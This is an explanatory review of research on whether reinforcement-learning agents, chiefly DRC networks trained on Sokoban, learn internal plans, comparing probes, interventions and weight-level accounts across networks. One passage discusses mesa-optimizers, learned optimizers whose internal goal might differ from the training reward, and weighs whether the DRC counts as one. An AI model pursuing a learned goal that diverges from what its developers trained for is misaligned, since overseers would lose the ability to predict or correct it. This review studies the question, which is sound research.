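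The model *m* receives both the present activations and the future state *s*. In Sokoban it needs both, because the activations form a map of arrows and the future state shows which square a box has reached. But access to the future state makes the equation easy to satisfy in an environment where good behaviour is simple. If the right move is always to walk towards a visible exit, *m* can predict the action from *s* alone. In such an environment, only the intervention would provide evidence of a plan.

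In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the path-channel paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed checklist. They looked in the DRC for counterparts of four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states reachable by each action, a heuristic that determines which states to explore, and a value function that determines which plan to follow.

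| Standard | What the agent must show | What would repeat the finding in another network |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signs (Guez and colleagues) | It copes with new layouts, learns from little data and plays better with more time | Scores on these tests |
| Causally represented plan (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | A simple model can read its future actions, and edits change them as predicted | Probes and interventions |
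| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | It forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them | The same, plus evidence that predicted consequences change the plan |
| Search (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | It compares several plans by value | Competing plans and a quantity that selects between them |
| Components of search (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) | It has counterparts of states, transitions, heuristics and values | A weight-level account |

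The mechanism claim needs something like the evidence in the last row, because two networks could both have readable plans that control their moves and still build them by different algorithms. The existence claim needs less evidence. A network that never holds two plans at once might still plan in Bush and colleagues' sense, if it predicts where its only plan leads and revises it accordingly. Behavioural tests that rely on thinking steps can't show whether a ResNet plans, because a ResNet can't use those steps.

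### Correlates and reflexes

The 2024 paper has a good illustration of the gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. As well as the direction probes, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one to pick out the box that the agent will move next and another for the target that it will fill next. They then used each probe to edit the activations on hard levels. The table gives the average and best-case success rates in per cent:

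| Probe | F1 (%) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe predicts fairly well, but edits based on it rarely redirect the agent. If the researchers had looked only at the F1 scores, they might have concluded that the network uses a "next box" signal.

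A successful intervention is good evidence that the network uses the information being edited. Low success rates are harder to interpret, because the edits may have been too small. The researchers edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was, and they suggest that activations elsewhere on the board still conflicted with the edit. For the same reason, a few failed edits in another network would not show that it has no plan.

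Another worry is that the probe itself computes the future moves from general features of the board. The probes' small size and the poor results of probes applied to the raw observation both count against this. In Bush and colleagues' checkpoints from early in training, probes also predicted the network's future moves less accurately, although its architecture and the kinds of boards it saw were the same. The later improvement must come from something that training changed.

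Researchers also choose a probe's labels in advance, so they may find only the concepts they thought of. Taufeeque and colleagues partly avoided this with sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time. Some of the features matched the agent's next move or the targets, but single channels already contained all of these. The channels matched the next-move labels better than the features did, by an average of 5.9 percentage points of F1. This supports the channel labels for the next move and the targets, but not for the long-term plan.

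Future moves can also be predictable when the agent has no plan. For example, an agent might get through a maze by always keeping a wall on its left, considering only its next step. The nearby walls determine its direction at each square, so a probe with access to features that represent the walls well could predict the whole route in advance.

If the Sokoban agent's habits were that simple, the probes on the raw observation would have done better. Interventions provide a better reply, but the location of the edit matters. In the hard-level tests, the experimenters edited the activations at the square where the box already stood, which shows that the arrow there controls the next push. But an agent that worked by reflex might also have an arrow-like activation at that square just before it moved. An edit further along the route would need to change what the agent does now to show planning.

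Bush and colleagues' interventions come closer to this, because they marked squares ahead on the short path as "never". But they also edited the first square of the long path, so the headline success rates don't separate the two effects. The later work on the weights provides more direct evidence. It found that negative values from a wall erased the path leading to that wall. Whether the route survived depended on what lay at its far end, which is hard to explain as a reflex.

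### Two results for the agent's own route

The two intervention studies report very different success rates. Bush and colleagues moved the agent from a short path to a long one in 90% to 99% of their handmade levels, depending on the layer. Taufeeque and colleagues' edits using an agent-direction probe worked at most 20.7% of the time on hard levels. Both teams studied a DRC(3,3), but their tests had little else in common.

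In the handmade levels, both paths lead to a solution, and the agent doesn't have to push a box along the way. On hard levels, the agent is often in the middle of pushing a box, and many alternative moves would be mistakes.

Bush and colleagues kept editing several squares as the agent walked, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one. Their labels also differ, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as the same. Bush and colleagues label a square by how the agent will arrive at it, while Taufeeque and colleagues label it by how the agent will leave.

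The mathematics of the edits differs too. If *h* is the vector of activations and *p* the probe's weights for a direction, Bush and colleagues used

h′ = h + p

which raises the probe's score by the same amount, ‖p‖², whatever the score was before. Taufeeque and colleagues chose a target score α and used

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If the score for "up" is 4 and α is 10, this adds 6. The researchers report that they saw no effects on hard levels without this more precise method, so the method is unlikely to explain their lower success rate.

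The difference between the levels probably explains more. Taufeeque and colleagues also built a small level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent. Without intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When they used the agent-direction probe to mark one path on the first step, the agent followed it, whichever side they chose. So these edits can steer the agent in this network too. In other levels with several workable routes, the agent-direction edits had less influence, and the box-direction edits guided the agent better. The researchers concluded that the network prioritizes its plans for boxes and uses the agent's own directions as a secondary guide.

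In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent-movement channels directly and succeeded 53.2% of the time, well below the rate for the box-movement channels. They explain that the sample included steps where the agent was pushing a box, and that the agent-movement channels don't affect the next move during those steps. This explanation fits the handmade levels, where the agent was walking.

Pushing can't be the whole explanation, though. If edits to the agent channels never work during a push, then at least 53.2% of the steps in the sample must have been walking steps. Assuming a similar mix in the earlier sample, the probe's 20.7% success rate would be at most 39% on walking steps, still far below 90%. The probe probably also gave the researchers poor control over the agent's route, and editing a single square made the test harder. Repeating both tests on walking steps alone would show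 how much each factor contributes.

The high figures also need some caution. In layer 3, five sets of random vectors moved the agent to the long path in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Given that average and spread, at least one set must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels, so some random vectors were nearly as effective as a probe. The probe vectors were much more consistent, and that is better evidence for them than their high success rates.

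The two results are compatible, but a team that tested a new network with only one of these methods could report that agent-direction edits nearly always work or that they mostly fail, depending on which method it chose. Anyone comparing networks would need to use the same kinds of levels and edit the same number of squares for the same length of time.

### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues saw decoded paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. They concluded that the agent's algorithm resembles a parallel bidirectional search that evaluates plans as it goes. Searching from both ends can be especially efficient, which they suggest may be why the DRC could compete with architectures built to search only forwards.

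In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They had seen plans change over time, but had not found several plans at once or a mechanism for choosing between them. This is not a dispute between rival groups, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, is an author of both papers and of the later work on path channels.

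One of the researchers' reasons was that they had looked for plan values and not found them. They trained probes to predict the output of the network's value head. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this output, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network compared plans by expected reward, the single-square probes might have shown different values along different routes, but the researchers inspected the results by eye and found no such pattern.

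The high scores do have a simpler explanation. A probe given only each channel's average over the board did almost as well as one given the full input. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so the number of steps left largely determines the future reward. The probe could therefore estimate the value by counting the squares the agent plans to step on.

Their other reason came from comparing the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores board positions in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. They estimated the distance left by adding up the rows and columns between each box and its nearest target. If the DRC worked like A*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* explores more positions. They found little relationship between the two.

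This rules out only a close resemblance to A*. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged that the DRC might search with a different heuristic. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. This would make sense if the network extends many paths at once, because its thinking time would then depend more on path length than on the number of alternatives.

A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues had found much of what was missing. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, they could see both in the path channels after the first tick. The earlier probes were badly suited to detecting this because they gave each square only one label, even if two directions were active there. The search for values had also focused on the wrong quantity, the value head's estimate. In the 2025 account, the activation that marks a move also acts as its "value" by determining whether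 the move survives.

It is less clear whether these activations should be called Q-values. In reinforcement learning, Q(s,a) is the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. A path channel's activation corresponds to one direction at one square, and it rises and falls as neighbouring squares influence each other. It also doesn't reflect the length of the plan. In the test with two partly drawn paths, the network sometimes chose the longer one. Counting only pushes, that path earns about 0.6 points less, so a good estimate of Q would have been higher for the shorter one.

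The DRC also partly matches the other items on the checklist. Its plan extension kernels show where a box goes after a push, but they don't predict the whole new board. The DRC represents a route for each box separately, whereas classical search in Sokoban would treat an arrangement of the agent and all the boxes as one state.

If a stronger activation counts as a higher value, the way the DRC finds a route for a single box meets the 2024 definition of search. The network generates alternative routes, removes those that run into obstacles and keeps the one with the strongest activation. Nobody has shown that it compares complete plans for all four boxes in this way. Paths do grow from both ends, as Bush and colleagues reported, and the network has no separate score for each plan, as stated in the 2024 paper.

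Taufeeque and colleagues now describe their findings more modestly. The full title of their 2025 version included "a transition model and value function". When they published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they called it a "mechanistic description of planning" and dropped search and the value function from the title. In the new abstract, they attribute only "part of a learned transition model" to the kernels. This wording fits the evidence better because the analogy with classical search fails in several places.

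### The mesa-optimizer claim

*Interpreting learned search* also makes a much bolder claim about "mesa-optimizers." Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, and Taufeeque and colleagues explain a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it adjusts the network to increase reward. A mesa-optimizer is a second optimizer that training produces inside the network, and its goal might differ from the reward.

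According to Taufeeque and colleagues, there were no examples of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself performs optimization, when the term was introduced. Other researchers later argued that transformers, the networks behind language models, qualify when they fit a straight line to examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this "hardly agentic". They argue that the DRC is an agentic mesa-optimizer, because they can point to both its planning process and its learned value function. They add that its values differ harmlessly from the training reward, by leaving out the penalty for each step.

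The claim is reasonable under the loose definition if "internal reasoning" includes drawing and pruning paths. The DRC learned without a built-in planner, it compares routes internally, and the routes lead boxes to targets.

A stricter definition would require the network to represent a goal that it uses to judge possible plans. The evidence for such a goal is much weaker. The network's paths reach targets partly because the encoder starts them there and negative values stop them from continuing past. Water poured into a maze also reaches the exit without representing it as a goal. The DRC does more, since it suppresses failed routes and commits to one of the others. But it chooses between routes based on how soon and how strongly they connect, and a goal is difficult to separate from the process that draws the paths.

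It is also unclear how broad the network's goal is. Most of the reward in training came from finishing the level, which requires getting all four boxes onto targets. But no one has yet explained how the network coordinates the boxes, so the evidence that it contains a learned optimizer for individual routes is stronger than the evidence that its internal goal is to solve the puzzle.

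## Other training runs, sizes and architectures on the same puzzle

The two DRC(3,3) networks studied so far, one from Bush and colleagues and one from Taufeeque and colleagues, differ in their boards, step penalties and training times. Both contain a map of future box pushes that a probe can read and an experimenter can edit, so the map doesn't depend on those details. But both networks are DRCs of the same size, and only one has been explained at the level of its weights.

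Researchers have also changed the seed, the board size, the number of layers and ticks, and the architecture. They rarely repeated all the original experiments, so it matters which findings they checked. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) divides Bush and colleagues' results into eight claims, four about what the probes can read and four about how the plan forms. Some of these claims might hold for a network when others don't. For example, the claim that probes can read the plan from ConvLSTM cell states can't apply to a network without them.

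### Four more seeds

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program produce different networks, and a mechanism found in one could be an accident of its starting weights. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks for their path-channel paper.

They had sorted the main network's channels by eye, but for the other networks they wrote an automatic method. It measures how well a channel's activation at a square predicts a later move there in a given direction. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen square where the move will happen has a higher activation than a randomly chosen square where it won't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because many of the maps are shifted or inverted, the method tries several shifts and both signs. It labels a channel if the AUC exceeds 0.95. A long-term channel must predict moves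 10 to 50 steps ahead and do better at 50 steps than at the next step. A short-term channel must predict moves in the next 10 steps and do better at the next step than at 50.

The researchers checked the method against their manual labels for the main network. It found all four pooled next-action channels and three of the four grid next-action channels, and its F1 for the box and agent channels was 73.7%. Its counts for the five networks were these:

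| Network | Box | Agent | Of these, long-term | Of these, short-term | Grid next action | Pooled next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed A | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed B | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed C | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Seed D | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 3 | 3 |

These counts are rough. The researchers found only 20 box channels in the main network when they labeled it by hand. The automatic method has no group for channels that combine several directions, so it probably counted some of those as box channels. It also found five long-term channels, compared with eight by hand. The table is more useful for comparing the networks, which look much alike except for seed A. Seed A has only two long-term channels, too few to have one for each direction. The method may have missed some, as it did in the main network, or seed A may store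 distant moves in another way.

A search for channels that predict moves will tend to find channels that look like a plan. The weights between those channels are better evidence, because the method did not use them to choose the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels for each direction, and in all the networks the averages had high weights along the direction of travel, forwards and backwards, and weights near zero elsewhere. But averages can hide a lot of variation, and even in the main network, most of the individual kernels that extend "down" paths don't match the ideal pattern. The comparison between seeds also covers only the kernels for straight paths, not turns.

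The evidence for the winner-takes-all mechanism is less uniform. The paper's main text reports it in all four extra networks, but the appendix reports it in "most" networks and describes the weights between different directions as "negative or weaker". If "down" and "right" add less to each other than to themselves, instead of subtracting, both can stay active, and something else must determine the route. The paper does not report zeroing these weights in the other seeds, as it does for the main network, or editing the path channels.

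Four networks are also a small sample. The main network doesn't count as a test, because the researchers discovered the mechanism there. If only 47% of training runs produced plan extension kernels, all four networks would still have them about one time in twenty. The result makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of the random seed, but it doesn't show that every run of this training procedure would produce it.

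The pacing result also comes from several seeds. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the DRC(3,3) with a "do nothing" action, using three networks for each of four penalties. The shift from walking in circles to standing still is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run.

### Larger boards

The DRC's recurrent layers are convolutional, so they can process a board of any size. Its final layers can't, because they only accept a list of numbers from a ten-by-ten grid. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with probes that read the next move at every square, and combined the readings over the whole board. They left the recurrent layers' weights as trained on small boards. The replacement has 135 parameters instead of about 800,000, and on medium levels it picks the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time.

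With this change, the network solved some levels much larger than any it had trained on. In a public collection of Sokoban levels, it solved 221 of the 486 that fit within ten by ten, 38 of the 203 with one side longer than ten, and 64 of the 484 with both sides longer. The largest levels it solved had 378 squares, nearly four times as many as the training boards. Extra thinking steps usually helped only a little, and most of the benefit came from the first two to four, but the network solved one level only after 128.

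Larger levels tend to be harder in other ways and often have more boxes, so the falling success rate doesn't measure the effect of size alone. Some failures may also come from the replacement for the final layers. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore built a simpler test, a zig-zag level in which the agent must push boxes from the left through a series of vertical lanes to targets on the right. The route is obvious but long, and adding lanes makes it longer. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some lanes but couldn't find the rest of the way.

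The later work on path channels explains why. On large boards, the activations that mark a path fade as the path gets longer, and the plan dies out after about 10 to 15 squares. The network rarely needs longer paths on a ten-by-ten board, so training did not make the kernels stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 without retraining, a method they call weight steering. The steered network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level in which a path backs away from a wall, which the original network solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

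An invented example shows how a small change could have such a large effect. Suppose that each square on a path passes 80% of its activation to the next. After 10 squares, about 11% of the original activation is left (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If steering multiplies the share passed on by 1.2, to 96%, the activation takes about 56 squares to fall to 10%. A factor of 1.4 would raise the share to 112%, so the activation would grow at every square.

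The real network behaves similarly at each of these settings. With a factor of 1.2, paths reach further but still fade on much larger boards. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The paper is inconsistent about which factor solved a 40-by-40 level. It gives 1.4 in the main text and 1.2 in the more detailed appendix.

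Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. This doesn't quite fit the account that those kernels extend the plan. Other channels probably help sustain the plan, which would be consistent with the earlier finding that erasing their memory also lowered the solve rate.

Steering is still some of the best evidence for the account of this network. The researchers used the account to choose a change to the weights, and the network then solved levels it had always failed. They showed this on two families of handmade levels and reported no success rate for ordinary large levels. The steered network is the same DRC, so the result supports the idea that its method works on larger levels but provides no evidence about networks with different weights.

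### More layers or more ticks

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1), which, like DRC(3,3), apply nine layers of computation before every move. DRC(1,9) uses one set of weights nine times, while DRC(9,1) uses nine sets once each. DRC(9,1) has only one tick per step, which makes it close to an ordinary recurrent network, so finding a plan in it would show that repeated ticks aren't necessary.

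Both networks trained for 100 million steps, compared with 250 million for Bush and colleagues' main agent. Taufeeque and colleagues studied the smallest version, DRC(1,1), which has about 990,000 parameters and makes a single pass through a single layer at each step. The table lists their results together. Bush and colleagues gave the agents five thinking steps and Taufeeque and colleagues gave them six:

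| Network | Training steps | Unseen levels solved (%) | Extra medium levels solved with thinking steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9), Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 84.9 | 0.8 |
| DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 94.2 | 5.3 |
| DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | 89.4 | 5.8 |
| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | 99.3 | 4.7 |

The gain for DRC(1,9) is tiny, amounting to eight levels if Bush and colleagues used 1,000 medium levels, as they did for their main agent. The thinking-step test alone would give little reason to suspect that this network plans. Yet their probes decoded both the box-push and the agent-approach directions far better than probes on the raw board did. Giving the probes a three-by-three patch helped little, so the information about a square is again located at that square. The decoded plan also became more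 accurate over the 45 ticks that five thinking steps provide.

The behavioural test might miss this because a network that has already refined its plan nine times before its first move may have less to gain from thinking steps. In the table, the two networks with one tick per step gain the most from thinking steps, DRC(3,3) gains slightly less, and the network with nine ticks gains almost nothing. The four networks also differ in training and skill, so this is only a plausible explanation.

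Bush and colleagues also repeated their route interventions on DRC(1,9). Interventions on the agent's route succeeded very often. Interventions on the box's route succeeded less often, but still much more often than those using random vectors.

These tests can't show that DRC(1,9) plans in the same way as DRC(3,3). DRC(1,9) has 32 channels in its hidden state, while the main network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 38 box, agent and next-action channels, so DRC(1,9) can't have a copy of that layout. It might use the same kernels with fewer duplicates, or it might do something else. Nobody has looked at its weights to find out.

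In DRC(9,1), the probes found robust plans only in the later layers, with the box plan in layers 6, 7 and 8 and the agent's plan in layers 8 and 9. In DRC(3,3), they found both in every layer. The plan in DRC(9,1)'s eighth layer improved with each thinking step, but the network took more steps in the environment than the other two to arrive at a plan.

The interventions on DRC(9,1) worked only after Bush and colleagues multiplied the probe vectors by four, which makes the comparison with random vectors especially important. Interventions generally beat random vectors by the most in the layers where the probes were most accurate. The box interventions were an exception, working much better in layer 6 than in layer 8 even though the layer-8 probes were slightly more accurate. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network computes the box routes in layer 6 and only stores them in later layers.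 Interventions on the agent's route became more successful in later layers, as one would expect if the network computes that route after the box routes.

A team that edited only the layer with the best probe, using vectors of the original size, could have wrongly concluded that DRC(9,1) doesn't use its plan. Anyone testing a new network could make the same mistake.

### The smallest DRC

DRC(1,1) is a much weaker player than DRC(3,3), solving 28.1% of medium levels and 7.8% of hard ones, compared with 76.6% and 42.8%. If it plans, its plans are likely to be shorter or poorer. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on it and got an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted near-future moves well but did worse on distant ones than the probe on DRC(3,3).

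The plan also became longer and more accurate during thinking steps. With extra time, the agent waited longer before placing its first few boxes, which suggests that it avoided some greedy mistakes. The levels that DRC(3,3) could solve only with more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions. This was not true of DRC(1,1), so the extra time seems to help the small network finish short plans but not make much longer ones.

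DRC(1,1) also paces. Most of its cycles occur early in a level. Thinking steps removed just over 60% of these early cycles, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues infer that more of the smaller network's cycles are accidents.

They conclude that all three of their main findings hold for DRC(1,1): it causally represents a plan, the plan improves with computation, and the agent paces to gain time. Their evidence for the last two is similar to their evidence for the larger network. Their evidence that the plan is causal is weaker, because they describe probes but no interventions for DRC(1,1).

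### Two ResNets

All of these networks are recurrent and carry a plan from one step to the next. A ResNet has no such memory, so if it plans, it must do so in one pass through its layers. Both research groups tested a ResNet in Sokoban, with different designs and methods.

Bush and colleagues trained a network of 24 simple blocks for 250 million steps, in the same way as their main DRC. Each block has two convolutions, 32 channels and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Probes that read one layer at one square improved through the early layers and then got worse. Probes for box-push directions did best at about the tenth layer, and probes for agent-approach directions did best at about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes where to push the boxes and then how the agent should move.

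They also decoded the box plan layer by layer on the first step of four levels. The network had a successful plan by the tenth layer in two of the levels, but not in the other two. In one of the successful levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. Only one of those boxes could reach a different target, and over the next few layers the network changed its plan to send that box elsewhere. Routes also seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, as in the DRC. Four examples are too few to establish how the network usually works, but they show something like revision across layers instead of ticks.

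Bush and colleagues again multiplied the probe vectors by four for the interventions. Interventions on both box and agent routes worked very well at the first layer, even though the probes were less accurate there than in later layers. In later layers, interventions on the agent's route remained more successful than those on box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first drafts its plan in the lowest layer and refines it afterwards, which would make the draft especially easy to change.

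Intervening on the first layer may redirect the agent without changing a plan. That layer is close to the input, and its activations mostly describe what is on the board. No box or agent ever enters a wall square, so a probe trained on this layer may separate "never" from the other labels partly by recognising walls. Adding its "never" vector to the short route could then make the rest of the network treat that route as blocked. Any competent agent would then take the long way round, whether or not its first layer held a plan. Comparing against random vectors can't rule this out, because they would not have the same effect. A successful intervention around the tenth layer, where the probes decode the box plan most accurately, would be more convincing.

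Taufeeque and colleagues used a network closer to the ResNet from the 2019 study. It has 9 larger blocks, with up to 64 channels and 3.07 million parameters, and it trained for 2 billion steps. It solves 97.9% of unfiltered levels and 59.4% of medium levels. Their box-direction probe reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

These scores come from a probe on all layers at once, which takes 1,024 numbers per square as input, compared with 192 for their DRC(3,3) probe and 32 for Bush and colleagues' probes. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate probes on individual layers, the best F1 was only 63.9%. They suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan, but the large probe may also be combining features that the network never combines. They report no comparison with a probe on the raw board for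 this network, so it's hard to tell how much of the score comes from the probe's size.

The ResNet represents a plan, but their other main findings did not hold for it. The plan was no better after several steps in the environment than after the first, as expected of a network without memory, though it did improve through the first four layers. Taufeeque and colleagues call the plan representation causal in their introduction, but their detailed results include no intervention on the ResNet. The evidence therefore shows that future moves can be read from the ResNet's activations, but not that editing those activations changes its moves.

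In both studies, the plan for box moves is easiest to read a little under halfway through the network, at about the tenth of 24 blocks in one and around the fourth of 9 in the other. The later layers presumably have to turn the plan into a single action and no longer need all of it, though neither team tested this explanation. The agreement is encouraging because the networks differ in size, input and training time, but the two teams measured the plan in different ways and only Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses it.

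The ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues also complicates the idea that more signs of planning mean a better planner. It solves twice as many medium levels as DRC(1,1), but only DRC(1,1) shows plans that improve over time and pacing that gives it more time to improve them. Both signs depend on memory, which the ResNet lacks.

Even if the ResNets do plan, they may not use the DRC's algorithm. The DRC extends a path by applying the same kernels repeatedly, but each ResNet block has its own weights, so training would have to produce suitable kernels separately in every block that extends the path. A DRC can also choose between two equally good routes and keep that choice in its hidden state. A ResNet has to choose again at every step, and the agent could turn back halfway if the network doesn't break the tie the same way each time. Comparing the weights would show whether the ResNets have plan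 extension kernels and anything like a winner-takes-all mechanism, but neither team did this.

### More recent networks

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies Bush and colleagues' probing method to four large ConvLSTM networks in Sokoban. The networks have one, two, four and eight layers. Those with fewer layers have more ConvLSTM units side by side in each layer, from 15 in the single-layer network to two in the eight-layer network. All four solve nearly the same share of levels.

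The probes still showed a difference in when the networks plan. The study interprets this to mean that the shallower network plans less within each update but continues planning across environment steps, catching up early enough to play equally well. These results extend the evidence for readable plans to wider networks and other arrangements of ConvLSTM layers.

Transformers would be a bigger departure from the DRC. *Looped Actor* (2026) presents an agent that applies the same transformer block repeatedly before it acts, and it cites the DRC as a close relative. Both agents reuse their weights, and neither has a built-in planning algorithm. The DRC always runs the same number of ticks, whereas the Looped Actor varies the number of repetitions with the current state. It can therefore take more time over a difficult position directly, while the DRC of Taufeeque and colleagues had to walk in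 circles to do so. Taking more time is at most a behavioural sign of planning, however, and showing that such an agent plans would still require probes and interventions.

### Which evidence exists for which network

In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only the DRC. They acknowledge that a transformer, a convolutional ResNet or an LSTM without a spatial layout might learn a different algorithm, because each architecture makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Their weight-level evidence comes only from DRC(3,3) networks. The probes and interventions on other sizes and on the ResNets support the existence claim to varying degrees, but do not settle the mechanism claim.

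The table summarises the evidence from the two research groups. "Not reported" means that the group described no such test for that network:

| Network | Do thinking steps help? | Can probes or channels predict future moves? | Does the plan improve with computation? | Do edits to the plan change behaviour? | Is there a weight-level account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
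| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | partial |
| Four more DRC(3,3) seeds | not reported | yes | not reported | not reported | straight extension kernels in all, winner-takes-all in most |
| DRC(1,9) | barely | yes | yes | yes | no |
| DRC(9,1) | yes | yes, in later layers | yes | yes, with vectors four times as large | no |
| DRC(1,1) | yes | yes, mainly for the near future | yes | not reported | no |
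| ResNet with 24 blocks | cannot use them | yes | yes, through the early layers | yes, best at the first layer, with vectors four times as large | no |
| ResNet with 9 blocks | cannot use them | yes | yes, through the early layers | not reported | no |

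## Other environments

All the networks described so far played Sokoban, which has four features that make plans easier for a network to learn and for researchers to find. The game is deterministic, so a move in a given position always has the same result, and a plan made on the first step can stay correct until the end. The whole board is visible, so the agent can plan without exploring. Each push affects only a few neighbouring squares, so a three-by-three convolution can compute the result. Finally, the board is a grid, and each position in the DRC's hidden state corresponds to one square, so researchers know where to look for information about that square.

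Bush and colleagues relied on the last two features when they chose which concepts to probe for. They acknowledge that these features make the DRC particularly well suited to learning to plan in Sokoban. Researchers have also looked inside agents in environments that lack some or all of them:

| Environment and network | Deterministic? | Fully visible? | Only local changes? | Does the network keep the grid? |
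|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, DRC | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mini PacMan, DRC | no, the number of ghosts is partly random | yes | no, ghosts chase the agent from far away | yes |
| Heist, convolutional network | yes | yes | no, a key opens a lock elsewhere | yes, in the convolutional layers |
| ForageWorld, recurrent network | no, predators appear from time to time | no | no, predators chase the agent on sight | no |

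### Mini PacMan

In the version of Mini PacMan that Bush and colleagues used, the agent moves through a 13-by-13 maze and eats the food on every open square. Ghosts chase it using A* search. Each maze has four pills, and after eating one, the agent can eat ghosts for the next 20 turns. It earns 1 point for food, 2 for a pill and 5 for a ghost. Once it has eaten all the food, the same maze fills up again and new ghosts appear. The episode ends when a ghost catches the agent or when it spends 500 steps on one level without finishing it.

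The researchers trained a DRC(3,3) on this game for 250 million steps. They first probed for the agent-approach direction, as in Sokoban, but found little evidence that the network represented it. After some experimentation, they found that probes could decode a version limited to the agent's next 16 steps. They also tested a simpler label that only marks whether the agent will visit a square within 16 steps.

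It makes sense that the original concept failed in Mini PacMan. A Sokoban level ends when the agent solves it, and the agent never returns to many of the squares. In Mini PacMan, the agent has to visit every open square to clear a level and then starts over, so most squares have a next visit, which may be far in the future. The agent's direction on that visit can depend on ghosts that don't exist yet, in which case planning can't determine it.

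With the 16-step labels, probes that read one square could predict whether the agent would visit it, and reading a three-by-three patch added little. For the direction of the visit, the larger patch helped a lot. There are two possible explanations. The network might mark only the squares on the agent's route, each at its own position, without representing direction. A probe that reads the neighbouring squares could then infer some directions from them. For example, if the marked neighbours of a square are the ones to its left and below it, the agent will probably pass between those two. Alternatively, the network might represent the direction but spread it over several neighbouring positions.

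Bush and colleagues leave this question open. It matters because a set of squares without an order is not a complete plan. They also describe the direction label inconsistently. The definition refers to the direction in which the agent leaves a square, but the captions of the decoded maps refer to the direction from which it arrives. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one.

The decoded squares mostly formed connected paths that developed over time, as in Sokoban. But the agent seemed to plan only as far as a nearby target, such as a pill or an edible ghost, so its horizon kept changing, which a label with a fixed horizon can't match. If the agent is six steps from a pill and has planned only that far, the 16-step label includes ten later moves that even a perfect reading of the plan would miss. If the target is 25 steps away, the last nine steps of the plan fall outside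 the label and count as errors.

Bush and colleagues suggest that this explains their probes' fairly low F1 scores. They also saw the agent change large parts of its plan and apparently consider several plans at once. These impressions come from a few short stretches of play, and they call their probe results very preliminary. They report no interventions in Mini PacMan, so there is no evidence that the decoded paths affect the agent's moves.

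### Choosing a concept

Choosing a concept after looking at the results weakens a positive finding, partly because the concept may have passed its test by luck. If a team tries ten useless concepts and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Bush and colleagues don't report how many concepts they tried before the 16-step version.

A shorter horizon also makes the test easier to pass. With a horizon of one step, the label marks only the square that the agent is about to enter, which a probe could decode even from an agent that works by reflex. With a horizon of 16 steps, the label is harder to predict, but some of the route is still predictable from the walls and the agent's current direction, because an agent that doesn't turn back in a maze corridor has only one way to go until the next junction.

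Probes on the raw observation are meant to control for this, but in Mini PacMan they use at most a three-by-three patch, while the DRC's activations at a square can reflect walls and ghosts much further away. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues also tried five-by-five and seven-by-seven patches. These improved the raw-board probes more than the network probes, but the network probes stayed well ahead. The same comparison in Mini PacMan would show how much of the 16-step result comes from the layout of the maze.

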